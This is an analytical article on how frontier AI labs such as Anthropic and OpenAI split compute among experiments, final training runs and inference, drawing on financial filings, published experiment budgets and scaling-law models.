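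The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives at least $1.2 billion for training, research and internal use, or just over half of the compute bill. So the R&D share rose from about half to about two thirds in a year when revenue grew 14-fold. Tom's Hardware suggests that a chip shortage limited how much Anthropic could spend on serving customers.

Earlier press reports fit these accounts fairly well. Epoch AI's breakdown of expenses takes Anthropic's 2025 figures from The Information, which reported $4.1 billion for training models and a gross margin that implies $2.7 billion for inference. The total is $6.8 billion, 60% of it for R&D. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that compute spending in the first nine months of 2026 was $14.4 billion higher than a year before. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) puts spending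 for those months at $18.8 billion, so Anthropic spent about $4.4 billion in the same period of 2025. Subtracting that from the $6.8 billion total leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter of 2025, which is between the amounts spent in the quarters before and after it.

Anthropic's accounts are good evidence that it spends most of its compute on R&D, but they are no evidence that it spends most of its R&D compute on experiments, because Anthropic doesn't separate experiments from final training runs. For final runs to make up half of the $5.93 billion, Anthropic would have had to spend about $3 billion on them in six months. At the rate used for OpenAI's models, about $22 million per 10^25 FLOP, that would buy 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, around 26 times the highest estimate for GPT-4o. This seems like a lot for half a year, but Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its runs, and long reinforcement learning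 would cost more per operation.

The split between R&D and serving customers also depends on bookkeeping. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how it divides the cost of its shared chips among workloads. This became more important in the third quarter, when capacity under short-term commitments, at higher prices, made up $5.0 billion, or about half, of its compute bill. Charging those chips mostly to research, or mostly to customers, would change the reported split even if the chips did the same work. The third-quarter figures are unaudited and come from an amendment filed on 2 November, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

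### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 figures both come from the leaked accounts that Zitron published. The Financial Times reported the same $34 billion total for 2025 spending, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). R&D expense in 2025 was about two and a half times the 2024 figure, and $10.59 billion of it went to Microsoft.

Zitron believes the Microsoft payments most likely cover model training. The payments are probably the best available figure for R&D compute, though OpenAI may have rented some capacity elsewhere. They are a little higher than the $9 billion OpenAI projected.

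OpenAI paid Microsoft another $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, for a total of $17.2 billion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI. That implies it spent about $17 billion in 2025, close to the total it paid Microsoft.

The accounts don't separate final runs from experiments. Final runs would have had to cost about $1.06 billion, 2.7 times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, to make up a tenth of the $10.59 billion. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, so the share in 2025 may well have been below a tenth. A much larger model released in early 2026, or very expensive reinforcement learning, could have raised the share.

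### The cases compared

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Final-run share | Quality of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | Leaked projections; outside estimate of the runs |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $10.6 billion, from payments to Microsoft | Not disclosed | Leaked audited accounts, published by Zitron |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6%, or 12.2% without Hailuo | Prospectus; Denain and Wu estimated the runs |
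| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million, excluding its own hardware | 12.3% | Prospectus; Denain and Wu estimated the runs |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | Not disclosed | Press report of late-year projections |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion, including internal use | Not disclosed | Prospectus; Tom's Hardware estimated the split |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | Not disclosed; the final run cost $5.6 million | Unknown | Developer's own report, at an assumed rental price |
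| Ai2, OLMo models | Reported as environmental impact | about two thirds | Developer's own measurements |

The companies with the best accounts disclose the least about final runs. Every percentage for a commercial lab depends on an outside estimate of training costs, and Epoch AI's researchers made all of these estimates with similar methods. If they underestimated the cost of final runs, all three shares are too low. The agreement between the shares is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be.

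### How fast spending is growing

Total compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, the two largest independent labs, according to a note by Josh You dated 18 November 2026, which Epoch AI summarises in *The finances of AI*.

Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and $9.9 billion in the third, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). The Tribune reports in *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) that the third-quarter figure was 382% higher than a year earlier.

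Part of that increase comes from higher prices. If short-term capacity costs 50% more than capacity under long contracts, the third quarter's compute would have cost about $8.2 billion at long-contract prices, and growth over the second quarter would be as low as 46% instead of 76%. Anthropic expects to replace short-term capacity with cheaper capacity of its own as it becomes available, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Spending could then grow more slowly than the compute it buys.

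OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its spending on compute in 2025. Spending rose about two and a half times, from $6.8 billion to $17 billion, while the average size of its fleet was about four times that of 2024. The fleet grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s to 1.7 million during the year. The cost of an hour of H100-level performance therefore fell from about $3.60 to about $2.40.

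Anthropic has also committed to further growth. CNN Chile reports that contracts worth $69.8 billion fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is about 1.8 times the third quarter's annualized rate, not counting any new short-term capacity.

Spending on final training runs may have grown more slowly than R&D spending as a whole. Older work by Epoch AI found that spending on large training runs grew 2.4-fold a year. OpenAI's R&D expense grew at about that rate in 2025, which would leave the share spent on final runs unchanged. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew almost fivefold in the year to the first half of 2026, so if its spending on final runs grew only 2.4-fold, their share would have halved. But the 2.4-fold trend comes mostly from the years before long reinforcement learning, which adds to the cost of final runs, and nobody outside Anthropic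 knows how much it has added.

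## Why experiments take so much computing power

A lab can usually afford to train its largest model only once, according to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025). Before that run, researchers rely mainly on smaller runs to choose the network's design, the training data and dozens of settings. Many ideas fail in the first small test, and the rest have to succeed again at larger sizes, so a lab runs many small tests and a few very large ones.

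### How a lab tests an idea

Hugging Face, which hosts and builds open AI models, described this process in unusual detail in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The playbook covers the development of SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters.

Researchers start from a *baseline*, a recipe that already works, and compare it with a version that differs in only one respect. If they changed two things at once, they couldn't tell which one made the difference. When a change helps, they add it to the baseline and test the next idea against the improved version.

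For most tests of the architecture, the SmolLM3 team trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 45 billion *tokens* (short fragments of text). This took eight H100s about a day and a half, or roughly 290 chip-hours, which is 0.1% of the 276,480 chip-hours in the main pretraining run. The team also tested changes on the full-size model but stopped after 100 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion, which took a little under 1% of the main run's computing power. Some models are too big even for short full-size tests. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters, and the company ran some of its tests on a smaller model with 3 billion.

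The usual measure in these comparisons is the *loss*, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages because Wikipedia's text is easier to predict, but it isn't necessarily more capable. So researchers also give the small models test questions.

The savings from different improvements also overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute several well-known changes save, separately and together. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older kind of network, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold. A lab that has tested ten ideas separately therefore still has to test the combination, often by removing one idea at a time from the full recipe and retraining.

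To estimate what a full-size run will achieve, researchers fit a curve to the smaller ones. OpenAI used this formula for GPT-4:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss and C is the compute used in training. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute was used, and b is negative, so the loss falls towards c as compute grows. Researchers train several small models with the same recipe, find the values of a, b and c that best fit the results, then calculate the loss at the compute of the planned run. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI says it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It claims to have predicted only some aspects of the model's performance this way, and a low loss doesn't show which tasks a model can do.

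The last experiments are derisking runs, which test the whole recipe together with the software that spreads the work over thousands of chips. Tests of single ideas on eight chips can't reveal faults in that software. The SmolLM3 team had to restart its main run after 1 trillion tokens because of an unexpected problem with scaling up. The restart and debugging used 46,080 chip-hours, a sixth as many as the main run.

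### Settings that change with size

*Hyperparameters* are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much data the program processes before each step). In a *sweep*, researchers train a model many times with different combinations of settings and keep the best combination. Trying every combination of five learning rates and five batch sizes takes 25 runs, and adding a third setting with five values raises that to 125. The best values change as the model grows, so a sweep on a small model doesn't determine the best values for a large one, and a sweep at full size would take too much computing power.

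One solution is to learn how the best settings change with scale. For *Predictable Scale* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company StepFun trained 3,700 language models of different sizes with different settings. They found that the best learning rate follows a power law in both model size and the amount of data, while the best batch size depends mainly on the amount of data. The sweep took nearly a million H800 chip-hours, more than a third of what DeepSeek used for the final run of DeepSeek-V3. The formulas are free to use. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) covers similar rules for models that developers train further after initial pretraining.

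Another solution, *zero-shot hyperparameter transfer*, keeps the best settings for narrow and wide models close to each other. Researchers rescale the model's starting parameters and learning rates according to the width of its layers, and can then do the whole sweep on a small model.

According to *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws* (2024), models with fewer than 60 million parameters can also be enough to fit a loss curve, and the same formulas hold for models of up to 33 billion parameters. But the curve's constants depend on the data, the length of text the model reads at once and how developers split text into tokens, so a lab that changes any of these has to fit the curve again.

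Sweeps also matter for judging new ideas, because a good method with bad settings can perform worse than a weaker method with good ones. Researchers long believed that a simple training algorithm called SGD was much worse than the standard one, Adam, for language models. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up SGD with large batches, but they point out that later work found only a small gap between the two with the right settings. A lab has to tune an idea before it can reject it with any confidence, so even failed ideas take several runs each.

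### An illustrative ladder

The table shows how such tests could add up, counting the computing power used by the final training run as 1 unit. The numbers are invented, but the two smallest sizes match the tests for SmolLM3.

| Stage | Number of runs | Size of each run | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tests of ideas | 1,000 | 0.1% of the final run | 1 |
| Repeats of promising ideas | 100 | 1% | 1 |
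| Large tests | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Derisking runs | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| Synthetic data and unreleased models | | | 3.5 |
| Final training run | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Total | | | 10 |

The tests and rehearsals use 5.5 units of computing power, although none uses more than half a unit. Testing the 980 ideas that never reach a large test takes about 1.8 units, nearly twice as much as the final run. If the final run costs $390 million, the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, each first test costs $390,000 and each large test $39 million.

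The computing power a stage uses is the number of runs multiplied by their size. If runs are ten times larger at each stage than at the one before and one idea in ten survives, every stage uses the same amount. In the table, one idea in five survives the repeats, so the large tests use twice as much computing power as the repeats. A lab that can't predict well from small runs has to let more ideas through to the stages where each run uses the most computing power.

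Changing the ladder one item at a time shows what the final run's share depends on:

| Change to the ladder | Total cost | Share of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10% |
| 2,000 first tests | 11 | 9% |
| 40 large tests | 12 | 8% |
| One derisking run | 9 | 11% |
| No synthetic data or unreleased models | 6.5 | 15% |
| First tests only reliable at 1%, so the lab skips the 0.1% stage | 18 | 6% |
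| Final run four times larger; derisking runs grow with it and nothing else changes | 17.5 | 23% |
| A follower that runs five large tests and one derisking run, and skips the smaller tests | 5.5 | 18% |

The number of ideas has little effect on the final run's share of computing power. Doubling the number of first tests lowers that share by only one percentage point, because each test uses so little. The size at which a test becomes reliable matters much more. If small tests stayed informative however large the final run became, making the final run four times larger would more than double its share. If every test has to grow in proportion to the final run, the share stays at 10% at any scale.

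The ladder may also get the order of decisions wrong. In it, a lab starts with 1,000 ideas and pays whatever it costs to test them. A real lab more likely sets a budget first and then tests as many ideas as it can afford. The final run's share of computing power would then depend partly on how much money the lab has raised.

### When small tests mislead

Suppose an old method has a loss of 2.0 × C^−0.05 above the floor and a new one has 2.2 × C^−0.07, where C is compute as a multiple of the smallest test. The new method has a higher loss in the smallest test, but its loss falls faster as compute increases.

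| Size of the run | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the final run | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| 1% | 1.78 | 1.87 |
| 10% | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| Final run | 1.42 | 1.36 |

A lab that compares only the results at each stage would drop the new method after the first or second test. A lab that fits a curve would notice that the gap halved between the first two stages, from 10% to 5%, and might keep testing the method. But runs with identical settings can differ by chance, so the lab would need precise measurements to see this.

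Gundlach and colleagues found real cases in which the benefit of an algorithmic change depends on scale. They tried to explain an estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In small models, the changes they tested reduced compute less than 10-fold altogether, and adding published estimates for the changes they didn't test brought the total to less than 100-fold.

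They then trained Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the networks Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the two curves to the training budgets of 2023 gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage.

Gundlach and colleagues' other large case is a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules perform about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's group tested, but the Chinchilla rule does better at larger ones. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the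 original models. Tests that looked sound had produced a rule that wasted compute at full scale. Gundlach's group estimates that correcting it gave a 3.7-fold gain for 2023 budgets.

These two changes account for 88% of the progress in their reconstruction, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other changes, including all the refinements to Transformers since 2017 that they tested, helped by about the same factor at every size. Small tests therefore seem to work well for ordinary improvements but to underestimate the rare ones that matter most.

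The 352-fold figure is much less certain than the measurements behind it, because it extrapolates across several orders of magnitude of compute from models with at most 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs might also have scaled better with more careful tuning. When they varied the gap between the two fitted exponents by 25%, the two changes still made up most of the progress, which gives some support to the ranking but not to the exact number.

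Another possible explanation for why so much progress depended on scale, raised in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), is that researchers developed methods that favour large models because labs were scaling up. If so, the need for large experiments partly reflects what labs were looking for, and a lab with a fixed training budget could look for methods that work well at small sizes. The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues can't settle this, because they measure how each method scales, not why researchers found it.

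In reinforcement learning, the ranking of methods can reverse as compute grows. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a study done mostly at Meta, compared recipes for training models to solve mathematics problems. Runs with small batches looked better early on, but runs with large batches overtook them as compute grew. Allowing the model to write longer solutions also slowed progress at first but led to better results later.

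They used a curve that levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is the starting value of R, and A is the ceiling R approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. A recipe with a small M and a low ceiling does better than other recipes in short tests but worse in long ones, so labs most want to know the ceiling.

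Estimating the ceiling takes a long run. Khatri and colleagues discarded the first 1,500 chip-hours of each run as unreliable, fitted the curve to the data from then up to 8,000 chip-hours, and used it to predict the result at 16,000. For their largest run, they fitted the curve to data up to 50,000 chip-hours and predicted the result at 100,000. The predictions were close, but they extended to only twice the computing power covered by the data, whereas OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4 extended to 10,000 times as much. Their first tests were also large, at around 4,000 chip-hours, or 4% of the biggest run. Testing 1,000 ideas at that size would take 40 times as much computing power as the biggest run, so labs presumably have to be far more selective about which ideas they test in reinforcement learning.

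Hugging Face's rule of thumb is to reject any change that hurts a small model and to check more carefully any change that helps one. This is sensible for a team with little compute, since most changes that hurt at small scale probably hurt at large scale too. But a team following it would have rejected the new method in the table above. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that some algorithms do worse than existing ones at small sizes and better at large ones; if so, a lab that follows the rule would never discover them.

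### What 36 published innovations cost

Published research gives a rough sense of how much computing power successful innovations took to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations behind two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett chose these models because they were among the best open models at release and their developers had described the training in detail.

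For each innovation, Barnett calculated the total FLOP used to train every model in the paper that introduced it. The total for the original Transformer paper is 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including the tests that removed one component at a time. Barnett also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips where the papers gave enough detail. The Transformer models were trained on a single machine with eight P100s.

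Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Most of them do the same arithmetic more efficiently, for example by dividing it differently among chips, so researchers don't have to train a model to check that quality is unaffected. They can still require a lot of hardware for a short time. One method for spreading a model over many chips needed hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

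For the other 27, the FLOP used in development grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware speed grew 2.14-fold a year. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so the growth came partly from researchers spending more money.

Barnett then estimated how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a legal limit on compute. About half would have been possible under either a cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or a hardware cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

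However, the half that passes consists mostly of older innovations. GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train, and all eight 2024 innovations in Barnett's table used more than that. The one that used the most, a method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once, took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP. The hardware result is even weaker evidence about recent work, because Barnett had hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations and for none of the 2024 ones. If the trends continue to 2028, Barnett expects the median innovation that needs training runs to take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware to be about 1,000 H100s. Caps at that level might slow progress, even though developers used 10 to 100 times more to train frontier models in 2025.

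Researchers in 2024 had plenty of compute and may not have needed all of it. Under a compute cap, they could have run smaller experiments, stopped weak ones sooner or taken more time. Barnett therefore treats the figures as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute the innovations required.

These figures are a lower bound on the computing power used, because papers rarely report failed experiments and Barnett didn't count the earlier research each paper built on or later, larger tests of the same idea. The catalogue also leaves out post-training and anything that companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind haven't published.

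The missing part must be very large. All 36 innovations together took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost around $3 million at the rate used above for OpenAI's smaller models. OpenAI spent perhaps $4.5 billion on experiment compute in 2024 alone. Even if 99 ideas failed for each success, and each failure cost as much as a success, the total would be only about $330 million. Most of the remaining spending probably went to larger tests, post-training, synthetic data and unreleased models.

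### Experiment bills in chip-hours

A few developers have published what their experiments cost, which avoids having to infer it from financial accounts.

| Project | Experiments (chip-hours) | Final training run (chip-hours) | Share of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, pretraining only | 161,280 | 276,480 | 63% |
| Olmo 3, without synthetic data | 6.85 million | 1.49 million | 18% |
| Meta's study of reinforcement learning | more than 400,000 | None | None |
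| StepFun's study of hyperparameters | nearly 1 million | None | None |

Olmo 3 is a family of open models from Ai2, with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, found that development took 82.2% of its chip-hours. They separately counted another 4.9 million chip-hours used to generate synthetic data, because that work ran on a less powerful type of chip. Carbon emissions can be compared across both types of chip, and by that measure, with synthetic data included, the final runs' share falls to about 16%.

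This means Ai2 is no longer the one exception to the general pattern. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) puts development at about a third of the total for Ai2's older models, though Morrison and colleagues now describe the same result as about half. Either way, development's share rose steeply. The rise also weakens the idea that followers need fewer experiments, because Ai2 still isn't competing to build frontier models, yet its split is now close to OpenAI's.

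Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of training stages. Pretraining alone requires one main round of experiments, while Olmo 3 went through at least six stages, each with its own settings and data to choose. The final runs of the later stages are small, so experiments took more than 91% of the compute in every post-training stage and 97.5% in the work on mixing data. Extra stages can't be the whole explanation, because experiments also took 68.5% of the compute in pretraining, well above the overall share for the older models. Ai2 must also have experimented more within pretraining, perhaps because its largest model had grown from 13 billion parameters to 32 billion.

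Experiments took a smaller share of the compute for SmolLM3 than for Olmo 3. The SmolLM3 team ran more than 100 tests, but it started from a recipe that had worked for its previous model and had only about three months. The SmolLM3 figures also leave out post-training. In pretraining alone, the final runs took 63% of the compute for SmolLM3 and 31.5% for Olmo 3, so the omission of post-training explains only part of the difference. Hugging Face warns that experiments use a substantial amount of compute when a team wants to match the best models or doesn't have a proven recipe, and both conditions apply more to Ai2 than to the SmolLM3 team.

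At $2 per chip-hour, SmolLM3 cost less than $1 million and Olmo 3 about $17 million, while OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. These projects can't confirm how OpenAI divided its compute, but they show that experiments can use more compute than final runs even without the giant unreleased models that a frontier lab might have.

Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing power to study. It took 17% of the Olmo 3 chip-hours, excluding synthetic data, and the chips that updated the model spent about three quarters of their time idle, waiting for other chips to generate attempts. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 H800 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero. Their own study used more than four times as many, on newer chips, to work out a training recipe.

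## Where the compute goes when pretraining gains slow

Every month or two, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 research projects, partly to decide which ones get chips. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Chen said the hardest decisions are about projects OpenAI can't fund for now. He also said exploratory research uses more compute than training the models the company releases. If larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile, OpenAI could give some of the unfunded projects the chips that the next run would have used. It could also use those chips to serve more customers, lengthen post-training or generate more data.

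### How a lab divides its chips

A lab gets the most out of its chips when an extra chip would add the same value to each use. If an extra chip would add more to experiments than to the final training run, the lab gains by moving chips to experiments until the two are equal.

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the example of a hypothetical company that spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half of the compute serves customers, who pay $150 billion, and the other half goes to training. Raising the training share to 70% would cost another $20 billion and allow a model only 1.4 times larger. Capability grows roughly with the logarithm of compute, so Amodei thinks the $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

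A simple formula makes the rule precise. Suppose that a lab's compute is worth

value = a·ln(K_tra) + b·ln(K_res) + c·ln(K_inf)

K_tra, K_res and K_inf are the compute a lab uses for final training runs, experiments and serving customers. The weights a, b and c express how much each use matters. Each use contributes its weight times the logarithm of its compute, so each doubling of that compute adds the same amount. One more unit of compute adds a ÷ K_tra in final runs and b ÷ K_res in experiments. These gains are equal only when the lab divides compute between the two in proportion to a and b.

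In 2025, a lab like OpenAI used half of its compute to serve customers. If final runs still took a tenth of the rest, as in 2024, the weights would be 5 for final runs, 45 for experiments and 50 for serving customers. If a stall in pretraining gains halved the weight on final runs, their share of compute would fall from 5% to 2.6% and the share of experiments would rise from 45% to 46.2%. Even if the weight on final runs fell to zero, experiments would reach only 47.4%, because slightly more than half of the freed compute would go to serving customers.

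The formula overestimates how much a stall would shrink final runs, because a lab would still occasionally want a new model trained with whatever better methods its experiments had found. It would probably keep its final runs at about their current size and use the chips it bought afterwards for other work.

Labs also can't adjust as freely as the formula implies. Building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years, according to Fortune (2026), so a lab chooses its total compute long before it knows how many customers it will have. Amodei said demand then determines the split, with research getting fewer chips if more customers come than the lab expected and more chips if fewer come.

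A lab with chips to spare can also rent them out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s and made up nearly half of xAI's computing power at the end of 2025. Evidently Anthropic was willing to pay more for many of those chips than xAI thought they were worth in its own research.

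### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

In 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this mainly to a sudden rise in the returns to post-training. In its example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, the usual ratio before reasoning models. New techniques then made tripling post-training spending at least as useful as tripling pretraining spending. The first would cost another $4 million and the second another $400 million, so a dollar bought about a hundred times as much improvement in post-training.

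Epoch AI also estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In the illustration, that would reduce the cost of the final run from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

By the allocation rule, OpenAI should have kept adding post-training until the pretraining and post-training budgets were about equal. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time. Post-training at that scale requires many trial runs and a large supply of good tasks, and each trial is slower and more expensive on a bigger model. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. So OpenAI scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch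 AI isn't sure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. Nearly all of the extra money for experiments came from this bigger budget, not from the smaller final run. Even if GPT-5 had cost nothing to train, OpenAI would have saved only about $390 million, the middle estimate for GPT-4.5's final run. That is less than a tenth of the roughly $4.5 billion by which its spending on experiments would then have grown.

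Other labs, like OpenAI, held back on size. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. The largest runs grew about fivefold a year over the same period, which would compound to more than 50-fold. But the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat the best models from other labs.

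### Whether pretraining has stalled

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports from late 2024 that companies were no longer getting enough from larger pretraining runs, and the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 that followed. Many people took these events as evidence of a stall. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

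Labs may have stopped growing their pretraining runs for a while because post-training improved models with less compute, even if larger runs still worked as well as before. In that case, labs would return to larger runs once they had used up the easy gains from post-training, whereas the runs would stay small if pretraining itself had stalled. Epoch AI expected labs to return to larger runs. By one estimate that it cites, labs could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from a hundredth of pretraining to the same size in eight months, and any further increase would then take as much compute as enlarging the whole run. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

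OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it had trained the model in its largest run yet, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company hasn't published how many operations the run used or how long it took. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects another 400,000 chips to come online for whatever OpenAI trains next.

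The size of Astra's training run doesn't show how much of the growth was pretraining. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the model's internals when asked whether it was a new pretrained model, but said a large part of the compute goes into safety and alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. A very long reinforcement learning run on a base model no bigger than GPT-4.5 would be consistent with everything OpenAI has said about Astra's size.

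There is better evidence that OpenAI still values pretraining. In December 2025, Chen said that the company had spent half a year strengthening it. The following April, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Alex Kantrowitz that a forthcoming model, internally named Spud, was a new pretrained base that drew on about two years of research. He credited better base models for much of the improvement in coding agents in December 2025. When Kantrowitz raised the argument that labs no longer need bigger runs, Brockman replied that each stage multiplies the others, and that a better pretrained model learns faster in reinforcement learning because it makes fewer mistakes. In Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen still argued that pretraining wasn't dead.

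Executives who need investors to pay for data centres have a reason to say this. Their spending is stronger evidence than their statements, because OpenAI was short of chips for its main products and could have used the same hardware to serve customers. Pretraining gains probably became less attractive relative to post-training in 2024 and 2025, but there is no good evidence that they stopped.

### How many large experiments a lab can afford

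If a lab stopped final training runs and used all of its R&D compute for experiments, its experiment compute would grow modestly. At OpenAI's 10% share for final training runs, experiments would go from 90% of R&D compute to 100%, an increase of 11%. The increase would be 14% at Z.ai's share and 29% at MiniMax's 22.6%. These figures are upper limits, because a lab whose pretraining gains had stalled would still train models.

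A stall would have a much larger effect on the size of experiments relative to the lab's budget. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, define the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run as

E = x · K_res ÷ K_tra

K_res is the compute for experiments in a given year, and K_tra is the compute used to train the lab's models. K_res ÷ K_tra is the number of full-size runs that the experiment compute could support. The factor x, which is at least 1, accounts for smaller tests. If researchers can predict a full-size result from a test a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and the lab can run a thousand tests with the compute of one final run. Better algorithms don't raise E, because they make experiments and final runs more productive in the same proportion.

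In the table, a lab starts with 10 units of R&D compute and one final run of 1 unit. Its compute then triples every year, roughly the rate Amodei gave for the industry. x is set to 1 to keep the numbers simple.

| Year | R&D compute | Final run triples each year | Final run stays fixed | Pretraining stays fixed, reinforcement learning grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | run 1, E = 9 | run 1, E = 9 | run 1, E = 9 |
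| 1 | 30 | run 3, E = 9 | run 1, E = 29 | run 1.9, E = 15 |
| 2 | 90 | run 9, E = 9 | run 1, E = 89 | run 10.9, E = 7 |
| 3 | 270 | run 27, E = 9 | run 1, E = 269 | run 100.9, E = 1.7 |

When the final run grows as fast as the lab's compute, the lab never has enough compute for more than nine experiments of that size, even though its total compute is 27 times larger by the third year. When the final run stays fixed, E roughly triples every year and ends up 30 times higher. Almost all of that increase comes from the growth in compute, which multiplies E by 27, while the final run's shrinking share multiplies it by another 1.11.

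In the last column, the first run uses 0.9 units for pretraining and 0.1 for reinforcement learning. Pretraining stalls as completely as in the previous column, but by the second year reinforcement learning has made the final run so large that E is lower than at the start. A real lab would probably slow down before reaching the year 3 figures, because each tenfold increase takes ten times as much compute as the last. Still, a pretraining stall raises E only while the whole final run, including reinforcement learning, grows more slowly than the lab's R&D compute.

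The result also depends on whether tests have to grow with the final run. If a test of a fixed size stays reliable however large the run becomes, x triples whenever the run triples, E rises to 243 by the third year even without a stall, and a stall adds only 11% to that. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the refinements they tested helped by about the same factor at every size, so a stall would probably make little difference for that kind of improvement. It would matter for the rarer changes whose benefits appear only in large models.

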